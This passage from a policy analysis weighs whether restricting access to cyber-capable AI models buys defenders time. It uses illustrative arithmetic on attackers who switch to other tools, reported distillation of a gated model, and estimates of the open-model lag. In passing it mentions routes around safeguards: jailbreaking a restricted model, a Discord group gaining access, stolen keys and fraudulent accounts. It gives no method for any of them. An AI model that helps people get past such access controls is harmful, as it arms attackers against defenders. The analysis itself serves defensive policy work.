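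In Anthropic's September cases, two groups relied on public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which coordinate AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Anyone may download these frameworks, so there is no licence to enforce. The Cobalt Strike crackdown was helped by an owner with a copyright claim and by control servers that outsiders could see, and both would be missing here. Anyone who stole the files of a restricted AI model could run it on private machines, with nothing visible to take down. Providers need to prevent such leaks because they would have little chance of reversing them.

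### What substitutes do to the arithmetic

The illustrative example in the section on identity verification had 100 malicious applicants, of whom the check refused 90. That figure overstates the benefit if some of the 90 simply use another tool. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 60% of them find an equivalent elsewhere:

refused applicants who find an equivalent = 0.60 × 90 = 54

malicious applicants actually stopped = 90 − 54 = 36

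The gate stops 36 of the 100 instead of 90. It would stop 9 if 90% of those it turned away found an equivalent, and 72 if 20% did.

The check also refused 495 honest applicants, almost fourteen for every malicious one actually stopped. Honest applicants can use substitutes too. If 60% of them did, 198 would be left without a tool, or 5.5 for every malicious applicant stopped, the same ratio as if nobody had switched. So the balance depends on whether attackers switch more easily than defenders. Attackers probably do, because a hospital's lawyers may forbid a cracked program or a foreign model, and criminals face no such restriction. Hugging Face was able to switch to an open-weight model because it had the skill and the machines.

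The gate prevents more harm if the substitute is weaker. If the 54 attackers who switch can do only half as much damage with it, the gate prevents as much harm as stopping 63 attackers outright.

In CyberDualEval, open-weight models completed more than half of the risky tasks that the researchers could check, but this result does not show how many refused applicants would find what they want in those models. Criminals steal keys and attack dozens of companies to get access to Claude, which suggests that free models do not serve them equally well.

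A gate can also lead people to use substitutes. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the June export controls to help Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A customer who switches because of the restriction may stay after it ends, and then no American provider can monitor or filter what that customer does.

Some substitutes get better through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger, gated model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Antipov (2026), in *У Claude могли украсть кибернавыки* ("Claude's cyber skills may have been stolen"), reported in June that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of sending 28.8 million requests for this purpose. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives 151 million exchanges for an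 Alibaba operation described in the September report, and lists fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained keys among the means of access. If Anthropic's accusations against its competitors are right, a stolen account may help somebody build an unrestricted tool even if it gives no access to the restricted ones.

### How much time a gate buys

The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders ends when attackers can freely use a model of similar ability, so its length depends on how far open-weight models trail restricted ones.

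The 2026 measurements are hard to convert into a gap in months between open and closed models. CyberDualEval could not compare their abilities because most of the closed models refused the risky tasks.

In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months in general abilities. If that gap held for a model announced on 7 April 2026, the head start would end between August and December. In June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which is 8 to 14 months after the announcement. That forecast included companies that would restrict their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, and a restricted rival does not end the head start. Anthropic also had an interest in forecasting a date near enough to justify urgency and far enough away to justify the restriction.

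Antipov wrote on 25 June that a Chinese counterpart to Mythos had appeared less than three months after Anthropic's announcement, which suggests a much shorter gap. But a developer's announcement doesn't show that its model is equally capable, and many models have looked close to a leader at launch and then fallen behind in use. A reasonable estimate of the gap for Mythos Preview is four to fourteen months. The low end seems more plausible for writing exploits for known flaws, which open-weight models already do well, than for finding new flaws in large programs.

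This range applies to attackers in general. The head start lasted less than a day for the people in the Discord channel, and it would have lasted two months for anyone who could jailbreak Fable 5.

### Patching during the delay

The argument for a gate that will eventually fail is that it gives defenders time. Approved users find flaws and developers fix them, so the easiest ones to exploit are gone by the time attackers have an equally capable model. Even a gate that stopped only a minority of attackers would be worthwhile if it held long enough.

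The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to repair a flaw, and repairs are slow, as the section on vulnerability finders explained. For example, a flaw in a volunteer project might take reviewers a month to confirm and report, maintainers the full 90 days to patch, and users another three months to install the patch, for a total of seven months. If the delay lasts eight months, only flaws that members find in the first month are closed before attackers can find them. If it lasts fourteen months, members have seven months of useful searching, and if it lasts four, none of these flaws are closed in time.

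A head start helps a company far more if it repairs its own code and updates its users automatically. If Mozilla took six weeks from finding a flaw in Firefox to updating most browsers, an eight-month head start would give it time to do so for every flaw found in the first six and a half months.

Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, argues that defenders' time to patch has already shrunk from days to a few hours, and that deciding what to fix has become harder than finding flaws. If so, defenders can't use their head start only to clear a list of old flaws. They also have to get faster at repairs, because once the gate fails, an attacker will be able to search each new release as soon as it appears. Checking code before release helps, even after attackers have the same model, because flaws fixed at that stage don't need to be patched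 later.

The gate also directly helps only the defenders inside it. A small water company without access benefits when its suppliers repair the products it uses, but nobody has looked for flaws in the software it wrote itself or no longer maintains. When attackers get an equivalent model, they can start with such software.
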